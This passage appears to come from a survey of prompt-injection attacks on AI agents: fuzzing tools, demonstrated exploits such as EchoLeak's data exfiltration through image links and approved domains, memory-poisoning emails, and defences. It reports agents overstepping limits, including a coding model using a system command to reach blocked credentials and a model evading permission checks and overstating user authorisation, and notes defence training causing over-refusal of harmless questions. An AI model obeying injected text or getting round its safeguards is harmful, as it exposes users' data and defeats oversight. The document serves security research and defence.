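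AgentVigil chooses each seed by applying the UCB rule to the whole pool at once. Each new variant adds a visit to all its ancestors, which lowers their uncertainty bonuses and gradually shifts the search away from well-explored families. Ancestors keep their original scores, though, however well or badly their variants do. Wang and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search, but it is closer to plain UCB than to GPTFUZZER's MCTS-Explore. They preferred the simpler rule because testing each variant takes substantial resources. The loss is probably small, since plain UCB did nearly as well as MCTS-Explore in GPTFUZZER's own tests.

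The paper's introduction describes the mutators as customised, but the method section lists the five familiar operators, which GPT-4o-mini applies at random. Wang and colleagues add in the conference version that the mutation prompts include information about the context. AgentVigil made only 30 variants for AgentDojo and 100 for VWA-Adv, whereas GPTFUZZER had tested 500 templates in its search for ones that worked on many questions.

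### What the fuzzing added

The AgentDojo search attacked an agent running o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the VWA-Adv search attacked one running GPT-4o. The baselines are the handwritten injections that came with each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Baseline | AgentVigil's starting templates | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-Adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

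Wang and colleagues emphasise that AgentVigil nearly doubled the baselines' success rates. On AgentDojo, however, 25 points of the 33-point gain came from better starting templates and only eight from fuzzing. Fuzzing contributed more on VWA-Adv, with 16 of the 34 points. AgentVigil's 70% success rate there counts every prompt from the search; the five best prompts together reached 60%. The paper does not give the number of handwritten prompts in the baseline, so part of AgentVigil's lead may come from having more attempts.

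The ablation results support the same reading. Progress stopped after about four rounds when the researchers replaced the starting templates with AgentDojo's handwritten ones. It was much slower when they removed the scoring and selection methods and chose seeds at random. Because they removed both methods together, the experiment cannot show whether the bonus for new successes helped.

### Transfer to new tasks and models

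Before the search, Wang and colleagues split AgentDojo cases into 142 for fuzzing and 173 for testing. Halving both the user tasks and the injected goals in each environment gives exactly these totals, so the test cases probably combined new tasks with new goals. The next table gives the share of test cases in which at least one selected prompt worked. An asterisk marks the model they attacked during the search.

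| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini* | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-Adv | GPT-4o* | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-Adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-Adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-Adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The prompts transferred well to new tasks, with their success rate on o3-mini dropping from 71% to 65%. Transfer to new models was much less reliable. The prompts beat the handwritten baseline on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini but did worse than it on Claude in both benchmarks and on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude is more vulnerable to simpler prompts. The lead over the baseline also shrank on a later version of o3-mini, where the test success rates were 76% for the prompts and 49%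 for the baseline.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks very safe on AgentDojo but quite unsafe on VWA-Adv, even against the handwritten prompts. This is possibly because an illusioning attack only has to give the agent a false belief, while every AgentDojo goal requires the agent to take an action. On GPT-4o, AgentVigil's test success rate was 76% for illusioning and 42% for misdirection, compared with 62% and 20% for the baseline. The proportional gain was therefore larger for misdirection, the harder kind of goal.

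The researchers also tested some simple defences, without running a new search against them. Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut AgentVigil's success rate on o3-mini from 71% to 12%, below the baseline's 21%. Yet the paper claims that AgentVigil "consistently outperforms the baseline" against defences. A new search with the defence switched on might have found prompts that got past it.

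Finally, Wang and colleagues tried their VWA-Adv prompts on a shopping site. A user asked the agent to find a phone screen protector and list the reviewers who praised its fingerprint resistance, a task of more than ten steps. The attacker, using an ordinary customer account, had planted an injection in a review. The agent read it and went to a web address the attacker had chosen. Wang and colleagues call this a real-world case study. The shop ran on widely used open-source software, but for ethical reasons they tested a local copy. They report no success rate.

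### Finer feedback and newer models

Hofer and colleagues gave their search more information than AgentVigil receives. A language model wrote injections for AgentDojo and saw the agent's full response, its tool calls and a score from 1 to 10 for how willing the agent seemed to follow the attack. Across 80 pairs of tasks and goals, the best version succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B but only 4.7% on GPT-5. Over four separate searches, however, it succeeded against GPT-5 at least once on 30% of the pairs.

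The success rate depended heavily on the attacking model. On GPT-5, it fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5. AgentVigil used the still weaker GPT-4o-mini, so its results may understate what the same search could do with a stronger attacking model. Safety training also sometimes interfered with the attacks, and a few injections contained warnings to the target that they were malicious.

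Hofer and colleagues also tested the white-box attack GCG. The strings it found on Qwen3-4B also worked on larger Qwen models, but they succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker targeting a commercial agent therefore has good reason to search for working prompts on that agent directly.

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order in which an agent calls its tools instead of code coverage. If a failed injection makes the agent use a new tool, or use familiar tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps that injection as a seed. The search can then build on an injection that got the agent to open a file but not to send it. The tester has to record the agent's tool calls, which is easy for a developer but usually impossible for an outsider.

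With up to 100 runs for each AgentDojo user task, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the injected goals at least once on GPT-4.1, compared with 37.7% for a black-box fuzzer. Without feedback from tool calls, VeriGrey's rate fell to 59.6% overall and halved on hard goals, from 43.3% to 21.6%, probably because hard goals need more steps and so give the feedback more partial progress to detect. A new mutation method contributed even more to the overall rate, which fell to 44.0% without it.

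AgentVigil's code was not public, so for this comparison Zhang and colleagues wrote a simpler black-box fuzzer inspired by it, without the curated starting templates or the scoring. The results show that feedback from tools helps VeriGrey, but not by how much VeriGrey would beat AgentVigil itself.

VeriGrey also succeeded against newer models. The team tested ten malicious skills from the public registry for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and only one worked in its original form. With up to 20 runs per skill, VeriGrey found working variants of nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

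All the AgentDojo rates above are for text in a tool's output. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, moved the same text from a tool's output to its description, which an agent reads before deciding which tools to use. The attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 54.9% to 6.8% on GPT-4.1. Among the 13 models tested, the order of the two models changed in 35 of 78 pairs. A ranking of models by AgentDojo scores may therefore be wrong for an agent that installs tools written by strangers.

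### ChainFuzzer: weaknesses that span several tools

AgentVigil searches for wording that an agent will obey. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for combinations of tools that are dangerous together. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program on the user's machine.

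ChainFuzzer counts a vulnerability when untrusted text can reach a sensitive operation through an agent's tools. The five kinds of sensitive operation are running a system command, running code, sending a network request, filling in a web template and querying a database. The text may come from outside content or from a malicious user of an agent hosted on someone else's server.

ChainFuzzer first reads the tools' source code to find those whose inputs can reach a sensitive operation, then works backwards to build chains from other tools that could supply those inputs. For each chain, a language model writes a user request meant to make the agent call the tools in that order. If the agent does something else, the model revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. ChainFuzzer then inserts a harmful test input at the start of the chain and varies it if the agent's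 model refuses.

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications, all using GPT-5.1. It found 2,388 possible chains, and in a manual check of 200, every link was correct in 183. It produced reliable requests for 2,213 chains and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool, so a tester who checked each tool separately would have missed them. ChainFuzzer took an average of 3.4 hours per application.

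Automatic checks on the sensitive operation confirmed each finding, but some checks were stricter than others. For code, templates and database queries, the test input had to produce a visible effect. For system commands, the largest group with 121 findings, the input only had to influence what the command function received, which does not prove that an attacker could do damage that way.

Only 140 of the vulnerabilities began with outside content, as in indirect injection. The other 225 began with a malicious user, which is a serious problem for a hosted service but matters much less when people run the agent on their own computers. Even in the 140 cases, ChainFuzzer had tuned the user's request so that the agent would follow the chain. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot choose that request, so the count does not show how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

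Wu and colleagues also measured how much protection the model's refusals gave, using 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities. The original test inputs worked in 18.2% of trials and the varied ones in 88.6%. The second figure is probably too high for vulnerabilities in general, because ChainFuzzer had already triggered all 100. But refusals had blocked most of the original inputs while leaving the vulnerabilities in place, so an application that relied on refusals would have appeared much safer than it was.

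## Prompt injection in deployed products and on live websites

ChainFuzzer found its vulnerabilities in applications that the researchers ran themselves. Commercial products and live websites are harder to study, and the evidence about them varies in strength. Researchers can prove that a product was vulnerable by demonstrating an attack on it, and an injection found on a live website shows that someone was attempting an attack. Neither proves that anyone lost money or data, which usually only a victim or a company with access to the logs can confirm.

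### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history, then adds the relevant passages to the input of a language model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can send them an email, so some of those passages may come from a stranger.

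Researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI applications, attacked Copilot this way. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team spent about three months reverse engineering the product and found the flaw in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account of the attack.

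The attack began with an email whose instructions seemed to be meant for the employee who received it. Microsoft had a classifier to keep injections away from the model, but the email never mentioned AI and the classifier let it through. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about one of the many subjects the researchers had written it to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email, and the model followed its instructions. The model picked out the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to an outside server.

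Two other protections should have prevented this last step. Copilot removed links to outside sites from the model's answers, and its web page could load images only from approved domains. But the link filter missed a less common link format, and one of the approved Microsoft services would forward a request to an outside server. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources, so the employee would have had little chance of tracing the leak.

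An attacker could steal anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and the files Copilot had retrieved. That is less than everything the employee could open, but the attacker would not need to know in advance which documents were valuable, because the model selected them.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" vulnerability in a major AI application. The employee did not have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to the email. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, which makes the attack sound more automatic than Ravia does. Embrace The Red had already described a way to make Bing Chat leak data through an image without a click, so the claim to be first is narrower than it looks. Ravia says earlier attacks required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious content, or greatly restricted what the attacker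 could steal. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls EchoLeak "an extended variant" of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May, and had fixed them by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and that it took that long partly because Microsoft had to work out which teams should handle it. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's advisory, which rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to the advisory, Microsoft had fully mitigated the vulnerability, customers did not need to act, and nobody had exploited it. The advisory does not explain how Microsoft checked, and outsiders cannot repeat the check.

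Aim has published conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a short Q&A, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked as described, it would have blocked the attack's entry point, but Copilot could no longer have helped with messages from customers or suppliers.

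Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The email was hard to recognise as an injection because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague, but it came from outside the organisation and called for information from inside it. This is a version of the "confused deputy" problem that David C described, and a filter could look for it without recognising every possible wording. Aim sells such a filter, so it has a commercial interest in the new category.

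### Fixes and "known issues"

Willison collected similar demonstrations from the second half of 2025. The vendors' responses varied more than the attacks did.

| Product | Found by | Where the instructions entered | What the attack could take | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a coding tool, connected to the ticket system Jira | Zenity Labs | A support email that became a ticket automatically | An access token from the user's code | Called it a known issue and advised users to connect only trusted sources |
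| Salesforce Agentforce, an agent for sales and customer service | Noma Security | A public form for sales enquiries | Email addresses of potential customers | Corrected its list of approved sites and restricted outgoing links |
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool | PromptArmor | Tiny text on a web page posing as a setup guide | Cloud credentials and code | Listed such attacks as known issues it was working to fix |

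Antigravity's default settings blocked its file-reading tools from opening the file that held the credentials, but did not block system commands that could read it. The model recognized the restriction and used a system command to get around it and continue with what it treated as its task.

Data left Copilot, Agentforce and Antigravity through addresses that the vendors had approved. Salesforce's list for Agentforce still included an expired domain, which researchers bought. Google's default list for Antigravity included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests. An approved list therefore protects data only if outsiders can't receive it through any listed site, and vendors have to keep checking this as domains change hands.

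Because Google classed these attacks as known issues, researchers also could not claim a reward for reporting them. This is reasonable for a company that already has a backlog of such reports, but it gives outsiders less reason to look for new variants.

### Attacks on agents in July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways over about ten days in July 2026. Adversa AI, a security vendor, attributes all four attacks to agents that have access to private data, read text from strangers and can send information out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

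That description doesn't fit one of the four well, an attack on Claude for Chrome, because the attacker supplied no text. Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that can work with a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar, and it has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security, a security firm, found that another extension in the same browser could fake the click, because Claude for Chrome did not check that it came from a person. OffSeq, which tracks software vulnerabilities, notes that the user must first install a malicious extension, and that the attacker can start only those nine tasks and cannot inject a prompt.

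An earlier flaw was closer to prompt injection. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* describes how researchers at LayerX used an extension with no special permissions to hijack Claude for Chrome, then steal files and send emails through it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic responded in May by limiting other extensions to a fixed set of tasks. The fix did not restrict which extensions could request those tasks, and Manifold's attack exploited that gap.

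In the default mode, the user must still approve a task triggered by a forged click. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs without approval. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical in that mode. A user can refuse an unexpected approval request, but someone who approves such requests all day may not read it closely.

Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic in May. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* says Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and later closed it as resolved. IT-Branschen, a Swedish trade publication, says Anthropic was already tracking the problem as part of a larger security effort. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight releases later, and confirmed that it still had the flaw. Anthropic had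 not released a patch by 14 July.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, a paper from the same month, examines a different weakness.

The attacks in this 2026 paper use text that resembles data the agent trusts, such as the identifier of an item on a page, a record of where a message came from, or the output of a tool. The text need not contain any instruction. Suppose an agent works from a numbered list of the buttons on a shopping page. If a customer's review imitated an entry in that list, the agent might press the wrong button while trying to do what its user asked.

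The researchers found critical vulnerabilities of this kind in widely used agents. In Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, an attacker could make the agent click on things the user had not chosen. In the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, an attacker could run code on the user's machine or tamper with software that other people would install. Separating instructions from data would not fully prevent these attacks, because a model that ignored every command in outside text could still act on false data.

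### False memories from a single email

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, attacked agents that keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. Agents such as OpenClaw can read email, use a calendar and work with files, either when the user asks or on a schedule in the background. The attacker sends one email, which succeeds only if the agent saves a false fact or preference, doesn't mention this to the user, and acts differently in a later conversation as a result.

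In 2023, Greshake and colleagues planted a lasting note in a mock assistant. Zhang and colleagues later used real agent software and a working mail server, but the inboxes and false memories were test material, so this was also a demonstration with no victims.

The attacker in this study cannot query the victim's agent or see its responses, so cannot fuzz it directly. The researchers instead built a stand-in agent and used it to train a language model, MemGhost, to write the emails. They compared MemGhost with the five handwritten attacks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark and with two automated searches that were also run against the stand-in. The table shows the share of cases in which each attack met all its goals.

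| Attack | GPT-5.4, background | GPT-5.4, user's request | Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | Claude Sonnet 4.6, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each handwritten attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evolutionary search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search with detailed feedback | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| MemGhost | 87.5% | 75.0% | 71.4% | 48.2% |

The evolutionary search is the closest of these to a fuzzer, but it keeps a new variant only if it scores better than the email it would replace. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 30% across the six models. The comparison favours MemGhost, which learned from a whole training run, while each search had only 50 rounds per case. The researchers also tested the searches on only 20 of the 56 cases they used for the other attacks. Even so, the second search did much better than the first on GPT-5.4 with the same number of rounds, which again suggests that finer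 feedback helps.

When the user told OpenClaw to list what it had checked and done, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it usually revealed the attack in its reply. A user who read the reply would still have to find and delete the memory.

### Websites that target agents' money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two websites that attackers built. ThreatLabz, the research team of the security vendor Zscaler, found both on the live web. The attackers had manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find each site, and had placed instructions where a human visitor would not see them.

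One site posed as the documentation for a Python software library. It told coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and guided them through paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for agents to treat the site as the authoritative one and rank it first, presumably so they would send people there.

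ThreatLabz then tested its own agent on the sites in a sandbox, using 26 different models. Four models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model made this mistake when the real site was available for comparison.

The request to pay for a licence key resembles the false corrections that worked so well in Watson and colleagues' industrial documents. Programmers sometimes have to pay for a key, and $3 is a small sum, so the request looks like part of the job. But four in 26 is a share of the models that one vendor chose to test, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent in ordinary use would pay. That chance also depends on whether the agent finds the site and whether its user has given it a way to pay.

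The sites show that attackers tried to get agents to pay them, but the only payments by agents that Mascellino reports took place in Zscaler's sandbox. Money in the attacker's wallet would not prove that agents had paid, because the first site also tried to cheat human developers. No single company can fix the problem the way Microsoft fixed Copilot, since the same page can target any agent that reads it.

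### How common attempts are

Counts of attacks in the wild are small and come largely from companies that sell security products. Besides Zscaler's two campaigns, Infosecurity Magazine had earlier reported on ten injection payloads that researchers found in the wild. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents. These reports show that attempts happen but do not give a rate, which would require knowing how many pages or emails the researchers searched.

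Vulnerable products are much easier to count than attacks. According to Willison, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day in August 2025 on prompt injection flaws in a range of AI tools. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents and divided the attacks into as many as seven stages. After injecting a prompt and jailbreaking the model, an attacker may explore the system, make the compromise persistent, send it commands from a server and spread to other systems before reaching the final goal.

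Their abstract says that at least 21 of the documented attacks went through four or more stages, while their introduction says at least 15. They also found that attacks had grown from three stages to five over three years. Either count is evidence that researchers can now build elaborate attacks. But prominent cases are a poor sample of what criminals try, because a simple injection that steals a few dollars is less likely to be studied.

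Confirmed harm is even rarer in this record. Microsoft reported no affected customers for EchoLeak. AI Agent Store's *Data Privacy & Security Weekly AI News* (2026) lists a "real‑world exfiltration incident" against a coding agent in July, but a newsletter mention is not enough to confirm what anyone lost.

The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring, because a company could lose data to a prompt injection and never learn the cause. EchoLeak concealed the email that caused the leak, and a false memory may take effect long after the email that planted it arrived. Vendors could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they search their logs for attacks.

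### Whether fuzzing found any of these flaws

None of these cases is known to have come from fuzzing. Aim's researchers found EchoLeak by reverse engineering, and Ravia describes "tedious digging" through Microsoft's services to find one that would pass the data on. The team considered making random changes to the email's text so that Copilot would retrieve it more often. They chose a simpler method because they could not tune the changes without knowing which retrieval model Copilot used.

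A fuzzer that varied only the wording of an injection would probably have missed EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, describes the attack as a chain of several bypasses. If the fuzzer counted only complete leaks as successes, it would have had no useful feedback until all the bypasses were in place. No change of wording would have exposed the flaw behind Manifold's forged click either, because it was a missing check in ordinary code.

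Some fuzzing research applies to real products. PROMPTFUZZ's prompts, with manual changes, appeared to extract instructions from live applications, and ChainFuzzer confirmed vulnerabilities in popular open-source software. The hidden text on the two websites could also have come from an automated search, or someone could have written it by hand, since criminals have no reason to publish their methods.

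Companies can run automated searches for attacks on their own products before release. AI Agent Store reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published details of GPT-Red, an internal system that automatically generates and refines attacks. Companies may never disclose the flaws they find and fix this way, so the published record probably understates how much automated testing finds.

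## Defences and how well they hold

Developers have four main ways to defend against prompt injection. They can train the model to rank instructions by source, screen outside text before the model acts on it, design the application to limit what outside text can influence, or restrict the agent's permissions. The first two make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, and the last two limit the damage when it does.

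### Training models to rank instructions

Developers teach a model to rank its sources of instructions by training it on conversations in which a low-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, such as a web page that tells the model to drop the user's request. Each conversation ends with a reply that follows the higher-ranked source. The training data also needs conversations in which the sources agree, or the model may learn to ignore low-ranked text altogether.

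Li and colleagues examine two versions of this training, StruQ and SecAlign, for applications that can identify which text is data. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate fields with reserved delimiters, and fine-tunes the model to favour the instruction field. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to the same input, so that it prefers the reply that does the user's task over the one that obeys the attacker.

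Such training can work well on attacks like those it covers. Guo and colleagues' version raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness by ten percentage points. But the benefit of such training does not always carry over to other material. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that on one benchmark's coding tasks, attacks succeeded 82.0% of the time against SecAlign and 83.0% of the time against an undefended model.

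Datta and colleagues also found a fault in how earlier researchers scored SecAlign. Those researchers checked only whether the reply began with the attacker's answer, but a model may do the user's task first and the attacker's afterwards. When the whole reply was checked, the simplest attacks succeeded 38% of the time on a set of general instructions. Datta and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but anyone can confirm this fault by reading the replies.

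Both methods can make a model much less useful. Li and colleagues applied them to Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of open-weight models, and gave the models only harmless input. In one test, each prompt contained two exam questions. The table gives the results for questions from MMLU, the exam that Yu and colleagues used to check their fine-tuned model.

| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question | Second question correct |
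|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

According to Li and colleagues, the models learned to treat text late in the prompt as a likely attack because attacks in the training data usually appear there. Position is a surface feature of attacks and has nothing to do with harm. The naive attack in Liu and colleagues' benchmark adds a second task after the first, which is also what users do when they ask two questions in one message. Ignoring the second question is correct if it comes from a stranger's document, but if it comes from the user, the model leaves half the request unanswered.

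Two further findings in the paper are weaker than they look. Li and colleagues report that the trained models did badly on topics missing from their training data, but five of the six average scores behind this finding match averages from the two-question test, so it is probably the same effect counted twice. They also tested the models on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". The trained models' refusal rates ranged from 3 percentage points lower than the untrained models' to 12 points higher. The abstract's figure of up to 50% comes from an external filter, LakeraGuard.

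### Detecting and removing suspicious text

A detector checks the text that the target model will read and leaves the model itself unchanged. Usually, the application fetches a web page or email and passes it to a classifier. If the classifier flags the text, the application withholds it or stops the agent. One method, known-answer detection, relies on a helper model's vulnerability to prompt injection. It gives the helper a test instruction together with the suspect text. If the helper fails to carry out the instruction, something in the text has probably overridden it.

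Filters can also react to surface features. In Li and colleagues' tests, LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with attack-like words. When the researchers removed those words, it still rejected 47.7%, so the words account for only about 11 points of the 49-point difference. Something else about those prompts must have triggered the filter. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, removing the words cut the rejection rate from 53.9% to 23.8%.

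*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce such errors by examining the passages that led the agent to the action it is about to take. It finds these passages using the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model drew on each token. A second model then compares the passages with the user's task and a list of written rules, one of which exempts instructions the agent needs to do the task.

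The researchers tested six detectors. The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo and on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. "Usefulness" is the score on ordinary tasks without an attack.

| Detector | AgentDojo: usefulness | AgentDojo: ASR | WASP: usefulness | WASP: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% | 99% | 31% |
| PromptGuard | 40% | 13% | 99% | 26% |
| DataSentinel | 70% | 14% | 42% | 10% |
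| PIGuard | 71% | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 73% | 7% | 99% | 4% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 1% | 99% | 2% |

PIGuard looks like a good defence on AgentDojo, but on WASP it made the agent almost useless and still let through 13% of attacks. A developer who tested it on only one of these benchmarks would misjudge how much it impairs the agent. PIGuard also helped little when a model summarised long government reports, where one attack succeeded 86% of the time without a detector, 80% with PIGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher. Wang and colleagues built AgentWatcher and trained its second model on 20,000 examples, so the comparison probably favours it.

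Blocking a long document because of one injected sentence makes the rest unavailable too, as in Datta and colleagues' example of a 50-page financial report. Their system, SONAR, removes the suspicious sentences and keeps the rest. It splits the text into sentences and uses a small language model to score whether each one supports, contradicts or has no bearing on the user's instruction and the surrounding sentences. It then deletes the sentences that fit the task worst, along with closely connected neighbours, since an injection often runs to several sentences. The scoring model writes no text, so an attacker cannot make it carry out the injection, as can happen when a chat model does the cleaning.

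Datta and colleagues report attack success rates close to zero with little loss of usefulness. But a system that removes sentences has to decide which ones belong to the task. If it deletes an unexpected but genuine request from an editor's email, the user gets a message that reads normally but lacks its main point. If the system blocked the whole email instead, the user could at least see that something was missing.

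### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Training and screening both depend on a model judging text correctly. CaMeL, a design for agents, uses ordinary program code to control which steps the agent takes and where information can go.

Suppose an editor asks an agent to summarise the day's letters and email the summary to a deputy. A model that sees only this request writes a plan to fetch the letters, summarise them and send the result. Another model, which has no tools, reads the letters and writes the summary. Program code carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from. Before sending the email, the code checks it against a policy. According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL's email policy requires that the recipients come from the user and that all of them have the right to read the message and its attachments.

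One defence uses the user's request to fix the agent's plan in advance. Emails can then fill gaps in the plan's commands, but they cannot add a step or supply a recipient. An injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger therefore fails, even if the model that reads the email accepts it. This is the nearest equivalent to the parameterised query that protects databases from SQL injection.

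They can still fill that gap with something false. Wang and colleagues point out that a data-flow policy does not stop an attack that leaves the flow unchanged, such as an injection that puts a phishing advertisement into an email to the right person. A hostile letter could distort the summary in the same way. The design therefore protects well against theft but much less well against the plausible falsehoods that often succeeded in Watson and colleagues' industrial documents.

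Fixing the plan early makes the agent less useful. If the editor asks the agent to do whatever the deputy's latest email requests, the planning model can't set out the steps in advance, because they are in the email. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool, and an overly strict policy will block legitimate work.

### Rules in the prompt and checks in code

Deep and colleagues also used their automated attacker to compare written instructions with a much simpler check in code. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off and, again, three secrets in the system prompt. The attacker had up to 500 rounds of ten messages. The table shows when each defence first leaked enough to score 0.9 out of 1. Leaking all three secrets in full would be enough to reach that score.

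| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening by fixed patterns and a second model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| A statement that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 |

The ranking of instructions was stated only in the prompt, so its failure is not evidence about models trained to rank instructions.

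The output filter is a short program that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It works the same way however the attacker has persuaded the model. But the result of zero leaks is partly due to the test's design, because the filter and the scoring program both look for literal text. A reply that gave a secret in altered form could pass the filter and also be scored as no leak. The number of attacks is also uncertain, because the paper gives a total of 15,000 but describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

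Deep and colleagues' conclusion that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke is too strong for the combined defence. When they removed its output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.1, less than the score for leaking one secret. Layers that each failed alone within 300 rounds apparently held much better together, at least for 500 rounds.

An output filter can protect only text that the developer knows in advance. It would recognise a password in the system prompt but not a confidential sentence in a user's email. It may also block harmless replies that repeat a phrase from the prompt. For passwords, Deep and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to keep them out of the prompt where possible, which avoids both problems.

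### Narrow permissions and human approval

Developers can limit the damage from prompt injection by giving an agent only the tools and files that a job needs. For example, an agent that cannot open a mailbox cannot leak the emails in it. Developers can also make the software wait for a person's approval before it sends a message, spends money or deletes anything. Users can take some of these precautions themselves. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI advises people to give agents specific instructions rather than broad access.

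An agent's setting can matter more than its model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had worked by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. The two settings differ in more than permissions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of permissions, but the results still support choosing the narrower setting where possible.

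Limits of this kind have to be outside the model's control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with the permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task and no attacker was involved, but an injected instruction could exploit the same tendency.

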